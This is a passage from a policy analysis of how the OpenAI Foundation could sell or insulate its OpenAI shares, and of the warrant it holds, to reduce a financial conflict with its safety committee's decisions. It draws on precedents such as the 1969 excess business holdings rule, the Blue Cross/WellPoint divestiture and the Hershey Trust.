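Once the company is listed, SEC Rule 144 will probably limit the Foundation's ordinary sales on the stock market. The rule caps how much affiliates, meaning people or organisations that control a company, can sell without first registering their shares with the SEC. The Foundation is almost certainly an affiliate because it appoints the whole board. In any three months, an affiliate may sell up to 1 percent of the outstanding shares or the average weekly trading volume over the previous four weeks, whichever is greater.

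At the $852 billion valuation, selling 1 percent of the company each quarter would raise $8.5 billion, or about $34 billion a year. A holder of 26 percent would need six and a half years to sell its whole stake. The Foundation's stake has probably shrunk to 22 or 23 percent, which would take a little over five and a half years to sell.

The trading-volume alternative could shorten the sale a lot. If 2 percent of the shares changed hands in a typical week, the Foundation could sell 2 percent a quarter and finish in less than three years. The weekly volume of 2 percent is only an assumption, and a newly listed company often trades thinly at first because insiders still hold most of its shares.

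Rule 144 doesn't cap registered sales, so the company could register the Foundation's shares and let banks sell them in large blocks, as often happens when an early investor leaves. The limit would then be how much stock buyers will take. The largest stock-market listing on record, Anthropic's in November 2026, sold about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press. The Foundation's equity is worth more than twice that at the March valuation and about three and a half times that at November's $1.25 trillion valuation. The Foundation couldn't sell it all in a single day, but three or four very large offerings over two years might be possible.

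Private sales have been much smaller. In August 2026 current and former employees sold about $7 billion of shares in a tender offer, in which a buyer offers to purchase stock from many holders at one price. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported that OpenAI bought the shares itself, at an $852 billion valuation. If the Foundation had been the only seller in a tender of that size every year, it would have needed about 27 years.

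### The years in between

Selling half the shares would reduce the loss from a 10 percent fall in their price from $14 billion to $7 billion at end-2025 values, which is still seven years of grants at the planned rate. To reduce the loss to $1 billion, the Foundation would have to sell about 93 percent of the holding. A partial sale helps, but directors could reasonably worry about the endowment until the sales were nearly complete.

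A rising share price can also cancel the effect of selling. Suppose the Foundation had begun selling 1 percent of the company each quarter after the March 2026 funding round and had completed three sales by the end of November. It would have raised about $26 billion and cut its stake from about 22.3 percent to 19.3 percent. But at a company valuation of $1.25 trillion, its remaining shares would have been worth about $241 billion, up from the $190 billion it started with. OpenAI stock would make up a smaller fraction of the Foundation's wealth, but a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost it more dollars than before.

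Selling on a schedule also exposes a foundation to temporary drops in the share price. Suppose a safety delay lowers the price by 10 percent for a year, after which it recovers fully. A foundation that never sells loses nothing, but one partway through a schedule sells a year's worth of shares at the lower price and never gets that money back, and it loses more if it is selling faster.

The table compares three schedules for a $190 billion holding and assumes, for simplicity, that the price stays the same apart from the fall.

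| | Two years | About 5.6 years (1% of the company a quarter) | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold each year | $95 billion | $34 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Cost of a 10% fall that lasts only the first year | $9.5 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Cost of a permanent 10% fall after two years | nothing | $12.2 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Cost of a permanent 10% fall after five years | nothing | $2 billion | $12.7 billion |

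A foundation that sells over two years has a strong interest in next quarter's price, but only for those two years. One that sells over 15 years hardly cares about a brief dip but remains exposed to lasting damage until the 2040s. Which schedule is worse depends on when the hard decisions will come. If Paul Christiano is right about the near-term risk of losing control over AI, a schedule that ends in 2033 may end too late, and it is better to sell quickly and guard the SSC carefully in the meantime.

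The conflict is worst in the months before a listing, when a holder who plans to sell a large block in the offering, or soon after it, has a strong reason to want no bad news. The Foundation could reduce this pressure by agreeing on a price for the first block early, with buyers who pay later, or by spreading the first year's sales over many dates so that the proceeds depend little on the share price in any single week. It could also promise not to change the schedule in response to anything the SSC does, which would at least stop directors from trying to time a safety decision around a sale.

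### What the Foundation could do before a listing

The easiest step is to join the company's next tender offer. If the Foundation had supplied all the shares in August's tender, it would have raised $7 billion, enough for seven years of grants at $1 billion a year, by selling less than 4 percent of its holding. Tenders can therefore solve the Foundation's shortage of cash long before they do much to reduce the conflict.

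It matters who buys the shares. CTech noted that investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank had bought employees' shares in earlier rounds. But if the company buys the shares itself, the Foundation is negotiating with a board that it appointed and on which most of its own directors sit. Mispricing the shares would shortchange either the charity or the other shareholders. An outside valuation would help, as would a rule that the Foundation sells at the same price as everyone else in the tender.

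#### Cash instead of shares

Chan Loui's case for cash dates from 2024, when OpenAI planned to compensate the nonprofit for giving up control. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, made most of the argument and she agreed with it. Shareholders in a young private company often cannot sell, or can sell only a little at a time, until the company decides it is mature enough to go public. A nonprofit that received only shares would therefore look rich but be unable to make grants. The nonprofit's mission was to guide the development of advanced AI, and Wiblin thought money would do the most good while the technology was still taking shape. By the time the shares were easy to sell, he expected the nonprofit's money to be a tiny fraction of the total involved.

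Chan Loui compared the position to waiting for someone to die to collect an inheritance. She doubted that the company could pay mostly in cash, because it was short of money despite its enormous valuation. She hoped for a mix of cash and equity, and suggested that the deal might require the company to distribute some cash every year.

The worry has proved partly right, since the Foundation gave away very little in 2025 despite its wealth on paper. But this argument justifies selling only as much as the Foundation can usefully spend, and Wiblin himself warned that a field such as AI governance can't absorb $10 billion at once. Removing the conflict would mean selling tens of billions of dollars of shares a year and investing most of the proceeds elsewhere.

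Yearly payments from the company would do even less to remove the conflict. The Foundation would keep all its shares, so a fall in the price would hurt it as much as before. Its grants would also depend on the next payment, giving it a second reason to keep the company prosperous. The company would also struggle to afford an ordinary dividend. It had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, according to accounts published in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Every shareholder receives a dividend in proportion to its shares, so the company would have to pay out about $4.5 billion for the Foundation to receive $1 billion.

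Borrowing against the shares would also raise cash, but it is a bad way to remove the conflict because the Foundation would still bear the full loss if the price fell. Lenders usually demand more collateral or early repayment when the price drops, so a safety delay that lowered the price could cause an immediate financial emergency.

It would be better for the Foundation to pay part of its $25 billion pledge by transferring OpenAI stock to hospitals or universities, which could sell it when they were able to. This would reduce the Foundation's exposure without needing a buyer first. Stock would be a poor way to pay researchers who test OpenAI's models, since they would own shares in the company they were testing.

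#### Hedging

A hedging contract pays its holder when a share price falls. The simplest kind, a put option, gives the holder the right to sell at a set price. A put with a set price 10 percent below today's would protect the Foundation against a crash but not against the first 10 percent drop in price, which a safety delay might well cause. In a swap, a bank takes over the gains and losses on the shares and pays the Foundation the return on something else, such as a bond fund. A swap covering all the shares would remove almost all of the Foundation's financial interest in them while leaving it the legal owner.

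In a swap, a bank would take on the risk of OpenAI's shares and would have to hedge that risk, normally by borrowing shares and selling them. It can't easily do that with a private company's stock. After a listing it could, but its selling would lower the price much as the Foundation's own would.

A second and possibly more serious problem for the bank is that it would be insuring the Foundation against a loss that the Foundation's own committee, the SSC, could cause for good reasons. The SSC would also know about danger in a new model before the bank did. Any bank would charge heavily for this or refuse to cover losses that follow from the SSC's decisions, and those are the losses the Foundation most needs to cover. The Foundation would also have to avoid hedging more shares than it owned, because otherwise it would profit from halting releases.

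After the listing, the Foundation could still hedge the shares it planned to sell over the next few quarters, which would protect it against a temporary dip in the share price. But hedging can't replace a sale of the whole holding.

### The warrant

If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, it would still hold its warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold. If the $26.8 billion of share rights in the Foundation's tax filing is this warrant, as seems likely, it is already worth more than most large endowments. A 10 percent fall in the share price would normally reduce the warrant's value by at least $2.7 billion, because options tend to fall by a larger percentage than the underlying shares.

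A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 16.6 percent a year. The company is well ahead of that pace if the starting point is the price at the recapitalization, since the price had a little more than doubled by November 2026, after allowing for new shares. It would need to rise just under 12 percent a year from there to complete the tenfold rise on time, and the company would then be worth almost $6 trillion even if it issued no more shares.

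#### Within 15 years, or only at the end?

The concern in Not For Private Gain that the warrant favors speed depends on reading the condition as a tenfold rise in the share price "within 15 years". Under that reading, the Foundation would want the price to rise tenfold as early as possible, before anything could go wrong, and a later fall would not matter.

OpenAI describes the terms differently. It writes of a tenfold increase "after 15 years" and says the number of shares depends on how far the price exceeds the set price "at expiration (15 years)". On those terms, the price would be tested only once, presumably in October 2040. If it rose to twelve times its starting level by 2030 but fell back to nine times by 2040, the Foundation would get nothing.

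This wording removes much of the incentive to hurry. A six-month delay in 2027 would affect the warrant only if it made the shares less valuable 13 years later. That could happen, since a rival might take the lead and keep it, but the Foundation would gain nothing from the shares rising sooner. The incentive to hurry would return as the deadline approached. If the price were nine and a half times the starting price in 2039, a safety delay that year could cost the Foundation the entire payment.

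The larger problem is that the warrant rewards gambling at any date. Suppose the company can choose between a cautious plan that is certain to leave the share price at eight times its starting level and a reckless plan with an even chance of leaving it at 16 times that starting level or at zero. The average result for shareholders is the same, but the warrant pays nothing under the cautious plan and pays half the time under the reckless one. The Foundation therefore has a financial reason to prefer the reckless plan. A charity that oversees safety shouldn't own an asset that pays only if the share price rises enormously.

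The published description only summarizes the warrant agreement, which might contain exceptions, for instance if another company buys OpenAI. The accounts that Where's Your Ed At published don't clarify this, because they combine a warrant liability with other items in one $41.55 billion loss and don't identify whose warrant it is.

#### Shares now, or a gift

The company could exchange the warrant for ordinary shares with no conditions attached. At end-2025 values, $26.8 billion in shares was about 5 percent of the company. The exchange would remove the reason to gamble, and the new shares could join the sale schedule. But until the Foundation sold them, it would own more of the company than before. Other shareholders would have to accept an immediate dilution of about 5 percent, though some might welcome the end of an open-ended claim on their future gains. Someone independent would have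 to set the price, because the Foundation's directors also make up most of the company's board.

The Foundation could instead give the warrant to another charity with a similar purpose, separate directors and no power over OpenAI. If the gift were irrevocable, the Foundation would no longer hold a warrant that the SSC's decisions could affect. The public could still benefit, since a payment in 2040 would go to charitable work. The Foundation would lose a possible fortune, and its directors would have to explain why giving the warrant away served the mission better than keeping it. They would have a good explanation, because the mission is to benefit humanity, which doesn't require the Foundation itself to hold the money.

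No one appears to have proposed either idea for OpenAI, and the warrant's undisclosed terms might forbid a transfer. If the terms allow it, a gift is the cleaner remedy, but the Foundation could more easily accept an exchange for shares. An exchange makes sense only if the Foundation sells those shares soon afterward.

### Lost growth

OpenAI's main objection to selling would be that the shares might keep rising, as they have so far. In the example of three quarterly sales after March 2026, the Foundation would have missed a gain of about $12 billion on the shares it sold.

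The foundation would also have gained about $77 billion on the shares it kept. Selling on a schedule gives up much less in a boom than a single early sale, and it brings in cash that the foundation would keep even if the shares later crashed. Nobody knows whether OpenAI is more likely to triple in value again or to collapse. The share price already reflects the growth that buyers expect, so a charity that keeps its shares is betting that the company will do even better than investors think. If the directors believe it will because of what they have learned in OpenAI's boardroom, insider-trading law limits how they can act on that belief.

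A more interesting argument for keeping the shares is that they would be worth most when the Foundation has the most to do. If OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, AI will probably be disrupting jobs and creating new dangers on a large scale. Investors call holding shares for this reason mission hedging. Wiblin's point about timing is a good reply. Money spent on safety research before a dangerous system exists may prevent harm, whereas money that arrives afterward can often only pay for the damage. The shares would also be worth little in the case that should worry the SSC most, an accident that ruins the company along with other people's lives.

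### Price pressure and signals

Selling $34 billion of stock a year would push the price down somewhat. A 5 percent discount on the whole $190 billion would cost the Foundation $9.5 billion, but this would be a one-time loss, and the Foundation would then be free of the risk. Announcing the schedule in advance should reduce the discount, since buyers could prepare and would know that the Foundation was not selling in response to bad news. The other shareholders would bear part of the cost too, and would probably complain.

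Investors might also wonder whether the Foundation was selling because of something it knew. Thrive Capital, a prominent OpenAI backer, was selling part of its stake by August 2026, according to *Thrive Capital's first investor letter* (Stanciuc, 2026), and employees sold $7 billion of shares that month. Investors still valued the company at $1.25 trillion three months later. But a sale by the Foundation would attract much more attention because the Foundation, unlike Thrive or the employees, appoints the board.

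A fixed schedule deals with most of this. If the Foundation sells the same number of shares every quarter, investors can't infer anything about a quarter's news from that quarter's sale. They could still draw conclusions from an unexplained pause, which is another reason to make pausing difficult.

Investors would have one sound reason to pay less, which is that a foundation with no shares would lose nothing by halting a release, so they should expect it to halt releases more readily. Bracy and Aguilar want the SEC to make OpenAI disclose such governance risks fully before it lists. Buyers of the Foundation's shares would then know that the charity overseeing their investment no longer shared their losses, and could decide how much less to pay.

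## What happened when regulators made charities sell company stock?

American officials have pushed charities to part with company stock since 1969, usually because they feared that a charity, or the family behind it, had too much power over a business. Their rules mostly limit a charity's votes. Insulating the OpenAI Foundation would instead remove its financial interest and let it keep its votes. The precedents still help show how long a large sale takes, what gets charities to meet a deadline and how an attorney general may react.

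### The 1969 rule

Congress passed the excess business holdings rule in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. According to the IRS guide *Taxes on Excess Business Holdings*, Congress wanted to stop people from keeping control of a business by moving much of its ownership into a private foundation they set up.

Section 4943 of the tax code, as published in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, lets a private foundation hold up to 20 percent of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its "disqualified persons" hold. These insiders include large donors, the foundation's managers and their families. If they own 15 percent, the foundation may own only 5 percent. The combined limit for the foundation and insiders rises to 35 percent if the foundation can show that someone unconnected with it controls the company.

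A foundation that goes over the limit because of a gift or bequest has five years to sell the excess. It can ask the Treasury for five more if the gift was unusually large and also diverse or complicated in structure. The foundation must show that it tried hard to sell but could have done so only at a price well below fair market value. Before the first five years are up, it must also send the Treasury and its state's attorney general a plan for selling the rest, and the Treasury must find the plan realistic.

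A foundation that misses its deadline owes a yearly tax of 10 percent of the value of the excess shares. If it still holds them when the IRS demands or assesses that tax, it owes another 200 percent. At the recapitalization, an ordinary private foundation with 26 percent of the votes in a $500 billion company would have been 6 points over the 20 percent limit. After the deadline, the $30 billion excess would have cost it $3 billion a year, and eventually another $60 billion if it kept the shares. No reasonable board would pay that, so the government rarely needs to argue with a board about why it kept the shares.

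A foundation can get an extension if buyers would pay much less than the shares are worth, but not because its directors expect the price to rise. A diversification schedule for the OpenAI Foundation could apply the same test to any pause in sales.

Congress gave much more time to foundations that were already over the limit in May 1969. A foundation that, together with its insiders, held more than 95 percent of a company's voting stock had 20 years to reduce the combined holding to 50 percent and another 15, until 2004, to reach 35 percent. Time a foundation spent in court trying to change a founding document that prevented a sale did not count toward its deadlines.

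For these older holdings, whenever a foundation's percentage fell, the lower figure generally became its new ceiling, until the ceiling reached 20 percent. A 35-year timetable would not suit the OpenAI Foundation, but a ceiling that falls this way would, because the foundation's warrant could otherwise raise its stake again after years of selling.

### What the limit leaves untouched

If the 20 percent limit had applied to the Foundation's ordinary shares, the Foundation would have had to sell 6 of its 26 percentage points at the recapitalization. A 10 percent fall in the company's value would then have cost it $10 billion instead of $13 billion, reducing its exposure by less than a quarter. With a stake of 22 or 23 percent, it would have even less to sell.

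A private foundation might not have to sell anything. It may hold as much nonvoting stock as it likes, as long as insiders together own no more than 20 percent of the voting stock. A foundation over the limit could swap some voting shares for nonvoting ones of equal value, which would leave its wealth unchanged and just as dependent on the share price. A foundation with its entire endowment in a 19 percent stake in one company may also comply in full.

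These aren't loopholes to a lawmaker worried about family control, because a donor who has given away the votes can't use the foundation to run the business. But for AI safety, the worst result is an overseer with a large financial interest and few votes, because it has a reason to want a release and little power to stop one.

In 2018 Congress added an exception for companies that a foundation owns outright. The foundation must hold all the voting stock and must not have bought any of its interest in the company. Within 120 days of the end of each year, the company must pay the foundation its net operating income, minus a reasonable reserve. Large donors and their families may not work for the company, sit on its board, or have outstanding loans from it. A majority of the foundation's directors must be neither directors or officers of the company nor relatives of a large donor.

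The last condition is the most relevant to OpenAI. Congress let a charity own a whole business indefinitely only if most of the people running the charity did not also run the business. The OpenAI Foundation would fail that test by a wide margin because its board overlaps heavily with the company's. But the exception does not address the institutional conflict, and a foundation that uses it depends on its company for money even more than OpenAI's does.

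### Is the OpenAI Foundation a private foundation?

The 20 percent limit does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because the Foundation is a public charity. Some commentators suspected that the recapitalization had turned it into a private foundation. Ellen Aprill, a senior scholar at UCLA's law school, concluded in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity. She also explores what would follow if the classification changed.

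OpenAI's classification as a publicly supported charity once depended on very small sums. OpenAI claimed that status in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the last year before the recapitalization. A charity passes the main test if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. OpenAI reported 86.75 percent, or $7.7 million in contributions out of $8.9 million in total support. The rest was interest and similar income.

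Selling shares could make the public support test harder to pass. The form leaves out gains from selling capital assets, so the sale itself would not count against the charity. But interest and dividends on the reinvested money count as non-public support. Suppose the Foundation sold $10 billion of stock and bought bonds paying 4 percent. It would earn $400 million a year and would need about $200 million a year in public contributions to stay at one third. Contributions from any one private donor count only up to 2 percent of total support, or about $12 million here, so it would need at least 17 donors giving about that much each year. A fallback test sets a minimum of 10 percent, or about $44 million a year in public contributions, but has further conditions.

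The Foundation might find another basis for its public charity status, or attract large grants from governments and other public charities, which the 2 percent cap does not cover. If it did neither, a stock sale meant to make its judgment more independent could eventually turn it into a private foundation. The 5 percent payout rule would then apply and would help, but the 20 percent limit on votes could do real damage.

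The Class N shares are at risk. If the IRS measured voting stock by the power to elect directors, it could conclude that the Foundation held all of it. The obvious way to comply with the limit would then be to give up most of that power and keep the ordinary equity. The 2018 exception would not help while the two boards overlap so heavily. Before selling on a large scale, the Foundation should get an IRS ruling on its status and on how the limit would treat its Class N shares.

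### Blue Cross of California

The second precedent is the conversion of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, into a for-profit company. It involved an actual sale of a controlling stake, and the sale was quick.

State regulators approved Blue Cross's conversion in 1993 without making the insurer set aside anything for charity, according to Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* (2013). A year later, California's Department of Corporations decided that the deal had failed to protect the nonprofit's charitable assets. Blue Cross offered to give a foundation $100 million, but the department's commissioner refused. After long negotiations, Blue Cross agreed to hand over all its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion. The department hired independent consultants to advise on the company's value and on how to set up the foundations that would receive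 the money.

Most of that wealth was an 80 percent stake in WellPoint Health Networks, a publicly traded, for-profit health insurer. Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) reported that regulators had required Blue Cross to dedicate the whole stake to charitable purposes. Under the plan, WellPoint would merge with Blue Cross and pay shareholders $10 a share in cash, plus two new shares for every three old ones. Blue Cross held 80 million shares, according to Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996). On those terms, its holding would have produced about $800 million in cash and 53 million new shares.

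A new charity, the California HealthCare Foundation, received the WellPoint stock and sold it. Most of the proceeds went to a second new charity, the California Endowment, which was a private foundation. The HealthCare Foundation was a section 501(c)(4) organization, so the private foundation rules did not apply to it. That is probably one reason it took the shares, since an 80 percent stake was four times the limit for a private foundation.

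### Who set the deadlines, and why

The state and the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which licenses the Blue Cross brand to insurers, imposed terms on the HealthCare Foundation for different reasons. The state wanted the public to get full value for the old nonprofit's assets, so the conversion agreements required the foundation to sell its stock. The Association required the dated limits in the foundation's voting trust.

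According to Law Insider's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997), the association would let WellPoint keep using the Blue Cross name only if it stayed independent of the foundation and any other very large shareholder. This condition was meant to protect the company from the charity. The foundation agreed because it believed the brand added a good deal to the value of its shares, and it stated in the agreement that it wanted its investment to be "as valuable as possible so long as such investment is maintained".

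In a voting trust, a shareholder keeps the financial benefit of its shares but hands the votes to a trustee, in this case the Wilmington Trust Company. The HealthCare Foundation could freely vote shares carrying up to half of WellPoint's votes, but had to put any shares above that level in the trust. This cap fell to 20 percent on 20 May 1999, and two years later to a general ownership limit in WellPoint's charter.

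The trustee had almost no discretion. In elections it had to vote for the nominees chosen under the company's procedures. On most other questions it had to split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. It could not nominate a director or call a special meeting, and it had to oppose removing any director unless WellPoint's board agreed or the case involved fraud or similar abuse. At the start, when the foundation held 80 percent, these terms guaranteed the board's nominees at least 30 percent of the votes.

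The foundation still received the dividends, and it could borrow against the shares or order the trustee to sell them at any time. The voting trust therefore did not reduce the foundation's financial interest in WellPoint.

| Date | Foundation's stake in WellPoint | Most it could vote freely |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | 80%, about 53 million shares (estimate) | 50% |
| June 1997 | about 43% | 50% |
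| June 1999 | about 26.5%, 17.9 million shares | 20% |
| September 2000 | about 5% (estimate), 3.6 million shares | 20% |

### How the sale went

The California HealthCare Foundation cut its stake in WellPoint from 80 percent to about 5 percent in a little over four years. In its second biennial report, the foundation wrote that it had sold the stock "as directed by the conversion agreements" and passed on a net $2.5 billion to the California Endowment.

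The foundation made the biggest reductions in its stake through large offerings. Law Insider's *Stock Purchase Agreement* (1999), signed on 29 June, recorded its plan to sell up to 11.5 million shares to the public, about 17 percent of the company. The cap on the foundation's votes had dropped to 20 percent less than six weeks earlier. The timing suggests that the cap encouraged the sale, since shares without usable votes are worth less to an owner who wants influence. But the foundation had to sell anyway, so the cap may have made little difference.

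Under Law Insider's *Stock Purchase Agreement* (2000), the foundation also agreed to sell 602,800 shares back to WellPoint itself, which left the foundation with exactly three million. WellPoint's shares traded on a stock exchange, so both sides could check the price against the market, which would not be possible with OpenAI's shares before a listing.

The speed of the HealthCare Foundation's sale is encouraging for OpenAI. The foundation was able to register a large block and sell it in one offering instead of selling in small quarterly amounts. But 17 percent of OpenAI at the March 2026 valuation would be about $145 billion, nearly twice the size of the record stock-market listing. The OpenAI Foundation's stake at that valuation was worth about 59 times the whole Blue Cross settlement, before allowing for inflation. The WellPoint case shows that a charity can sell a controlling stake within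 five years, but it offers little evidence about whether buyers could absorb the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

The HealthCare Foundation also faced a milder conflict, because it worked to improve how Californians get and pay for health care while owning a large part of an insurer that might lose money from reform. Selling the stock ended that conflict. But the foundation had no power to stop WellPoint from launching an insurance plan, and the voting trust existed to keep it from controlling the company. After the sale, nobody expected it to supervise WellPoint. The OpenAI Foundation would have to keep supervising the company after selling all its shares, and the WellPoint case doesn't show whether a charity can do that well.

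### Later conversions

Lawyers reused the voting trust when other insurers converted, and in 2002 they made the duty to sell part of the agreement. Law Insider's *Voting Trust Agreement*, which covered the Missouri Foundation for Health's WellPoint shares, defines a "Divestiture Deadline" and "Delinquent Shares", presumably those still unsold when the deadline passed. New York did the same for the insurer WellChoice. Law Insider's *Voting Trust and Divestiture Agreement* (2002) named the Bank of New York as trustee for a public fund that held the stock.

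A deadline in a contract with an outside trustee is harder to ignore than a board's own policy. For OpenAI, a trustee could hold the shares due for sale and sell them on the agreed dates, while the Foundation kept its Class N shares outside the trust. If the trust also held the Class N shares, copying the insurers' voting terms would be a mistake, because the Foundation would lose the power that a sale is meant to protect.

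In other states, charities received much less than in California. Consumer Reports listed settlements of $70 million to $80 million in Georgia, $75 million in Kansas, $45 million in Kentucky and $28 million from one of two Ohio insurers. In New Jersey, the insurer dropped its conversion after courts agreed with the attorney general that it had charitable obligations.

Several of these payments came years after officials had approved a deal. Kentucky's insurance department approved a merger in 1993, and the state's attorney general sued over the charitable assets four years later. In Georgia, nine consumer organisations went to court. These cases concerned assets that charities had lost altogether, which is a stronger ground for complaint than a charity holding too much of one stock. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that the 2025 agreements with OpenAI are the states' final decision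 on the Foundation's shares.

### When an attorney general opposed diversification

In 2002 the trustees of the Hershey Trust, a Pennsylvania charity with much of its wealth in the Hershey chocolate company, tried to diversify by selling the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them, and the sale did not go ahead.

The trustees had a sound financial reason to sell, but the state attorney general, who supervised charities, opposed them. An attorney general is supposed to protect a charity's beneficiaries, but is also a politician who answers to voters. A new owner might have closed local factories, and local jobs can matter more to an attorney general than a better-balanced endowment.

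California's demand for notice of any headquarters move shows that it has similar local interests in OpenAI. But Hershey's trustees wanted to sell the company itself, while a sale of the OpenAI Foundation's ordinary shares would not hand OpenAI to an owner who might move it elsewhere. An attorney general would have less to object to, perhaps only that heavy selling might lower the share price and hurt employees who own stock.

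The Foundation could reduce the risk by showing both attorneys general its full schedule before the first sale and asking for their written agreement. An official who has approved a five-year plan will find it awkward to challenge the third year's sales. The agreement would also give the directors some protection if the share price later rose sharply and people accused them of selling too cheaply.

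### Packard and Lilly

A foundation that holds on to one company's stock can do very badly or very well. The Packard Foundation lost heavily on its Hewlett-Packard shares, while the Lilly Endowment gained from its stake in the drug maker Eli Lilly. The Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation were among the country's biggest private foundations, according to the New York Times report quoted by Slashdot.

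OpenAI could fairly cite Lilly as proof that a charity can do a great deal of good by refusing to sell its company stock. But Lilly's success is poor evidence about what the next foundation should do, because directors can't know in advance whether keeping the stock will turn out as it did for Lilly or as it did for Packard.

The comparison also leaves out the main difficulty at OpenAI, where the foundation's directors have a say in safety decisions that can affect the value of its shares. The Food and Drug Administration, which has no endowment invested in Eli Lilly, decides whether the company's new drugs are safe enough to sell. If the agency rejects a drug and the share price falls by a tenth, the Lilly Endowment has less to give away, but its directors could not have protected their shares by approving the drug.

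## Can an independent committee manage the shares?

An independent investment committee would give the OpenAI Foundation some of the separation that exists between the Food and Drug Administration and the Lilly Endowment. One group would decide whether a model is safe to release, and another would decide when to sell OpenAI shares. But both would work for the same charity, so a fall in the share price would still hurt the organisation that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) serves.

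Nobody appears to have proposed such a committee for OpenAI. The nearest thing is a campaign for diversification. In January 2026, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the EyesOnOpenAI coalition would press the Foundation to spread its assets in case an AI bubble burst. The coalition's stated worry was that the charity might lose its money, not that its shares might bias its safety decisions.

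### What the committee would control

The committee, or an outside firm in its place, would have sole authority to buy, sell and hedge the Foundation's ordinary shares. The Foundation's board would keep the Class N shares. Committee members would have no job, contract or investment linking them to OpenAI or its large investors. They should receive a flat fee, because a fee based on the endowment's value would give them a financial interest in the share price.

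A written mandate would set the committee's goal, such as the best long-run return or a sale by a certain date. Information barriers would keep test results, release dates and the SSC's agenda from the committee, and the committee's plans for the portfolio from the SSC. The Foundation's finance staff would still need to know how much they could spend on grants, but the committee could give them one figure without explaining how it planned to raise the money.

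Keeping safety information from the committee prevents it from deliberately timing sales around that information. Suppose the Foundation is about to sell 1 percent of the company, worth $8.5 billion at the March 2026 valuation, in the same week that the SSC halts a release and the price falls by 10 percent. Selling the day before the news instead of the day after would earn the Foundation an extra $850 million at the buyers' expense.

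UPMIFA, the model law on charity investments, also lets a charity delegate investing to an outside agent. The board must choose the agent carefully, set the terms and periodically review the agent's work. That review could breach the barrier, so an outside auditor should check that the committee has followed its mandate. A board that can dismiss the agent at will also keeps the final say over sales. An irrevocable trust, with a trustee whom the board can remove only for misconduct, would be harder to override.

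### Who could sit on it?

OpenAI does not appear to have announced an investment committee, a chief investment officer or an investment policy for the Foundation, though the board may have a policy that it has not published. In his March 2026 update, Taylor named Robert Kaiden as chief financial officer and said that the board was looking for an executive director, but he did not say who would manage the endowment.

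The OpenAI Foundation's board has plenty of financial experience. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) described Adebayo Ogunlesi, who founded an infrastructure investment firm that BlackRock later bought, as the board's expert on finance and investing. In July the foundation added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial services company BNY. Any of the three could help run an ordinary charity's investment committee, but they also sit on the company's board, so they could not serve on an independent committee.

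None of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors could serve on the committee. Nine were on the company's board in October 2026. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are on the SSC, so they know what the barrier is supposed to keep from the committee. They also attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. The Foundation gave Christiano that role when it announced his appointment.

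The Foundation would therefore have to recruit outsiders or hire a firm. BNY would once have been an obvious candidate because, as the Bank of New York, it was the trustee for the public fund that held WellChoice stock. But its chief executive now sits on both OpenAI boards, which rules it out. Many other large banks will want work on OpenAI's stock-market listing, and a bank competing for that work is not independent either.

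### Models from government, pensions and markets

The committee could borrow from three existing arrangements, which address different kinds of misconduct.

| Arrangement | What it was built to prevent | Who decides on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Blind trust for public officials | Officials favouring companies they own shares in | An independent trustee |
| Independent fiduciary for a pension plan | Executives putting the company ahead of workers' savings | An outside bank or trust company |
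| Pre-arranged trading plan | Insiders trading on company secrets | The plan's own terms, or someone without inside information |

#### Blind trusts

A blind trust works by keeping officials ignorant of what they own. The US government's rule on *Executive Branch Qualified Trusts* (2012) describes actual "blindness" as the most significant objective. The trustee sells some or all of the original assets over time and buys new ones without telling the official what they are.

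The original assets are the weak point, because the official remembers them. According to the US Office of Government Ethics (OGE), an asset that an official puts into the trust remains a potential conflict until the trustee sells it or its value falls below $1,000.

The Foundation would put one well-known asset into the trust, its OpenAI shares. By the government's own standard, the trust would not be blind on its first day. The trustee also could not easily hide later sales. The Foundation's tax filings give the value of its stake, and after a listing, securities law requires anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a company's voting shares to report the holding publicly. If the Foundation started at 22.3 percent and sold 1 percent of the company each quarter, it would take more than four years to fall below 5 percent.

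Keeping the trustee's sales secret also does little good while the Foundation still holds shares. Suppose SSC members didn't know how much the trustee had sold, and thought any fraction from nothing to half equally likely. At end-2025 values, they would expect a 10 percent fall in the share price to cost the Foundation about $10.5 billion. This is less than the $14 billion it would lose with no sales only because members think the trustee has probably sold some of the shares.

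OGE also recognises a diversified trust, which would suit the Foundation better. The trust may hold no more than 5 percent of its portfolio in one asset and no more than 20 percent in one economic or geographic sector. Its initial portfolio must also exclude companies with substantial activities in the official's main area of responsibility. This arrangement depends less on the official not knowing what the trust holds, since one company's losses can't do much damage to a well-spread portfolio.

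For an endowment of $140 billion, the 5 percent limit would allow $7 billion of OpenAI stock. A 10 percent fall in the stock would cost $700 million, less than a year of grants at the planned rate. The stricter rule about areas of responsibility would exclude OpenAI altogether. A trust like this could begin only after someone had sold most of the shares, so it is a good model for what the committee should eventually become.

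#### Independent fiduciaries

American retirement plans sometimes hold a large amount of the employer's stock. Executives who help run such a plan owe loyalty to the workers whose savings are in it, but they also want to support the share price and may know bad news that the workers don't. Some companies therefore hire an independent fiduciary to decide whether the plan should keep the stock.

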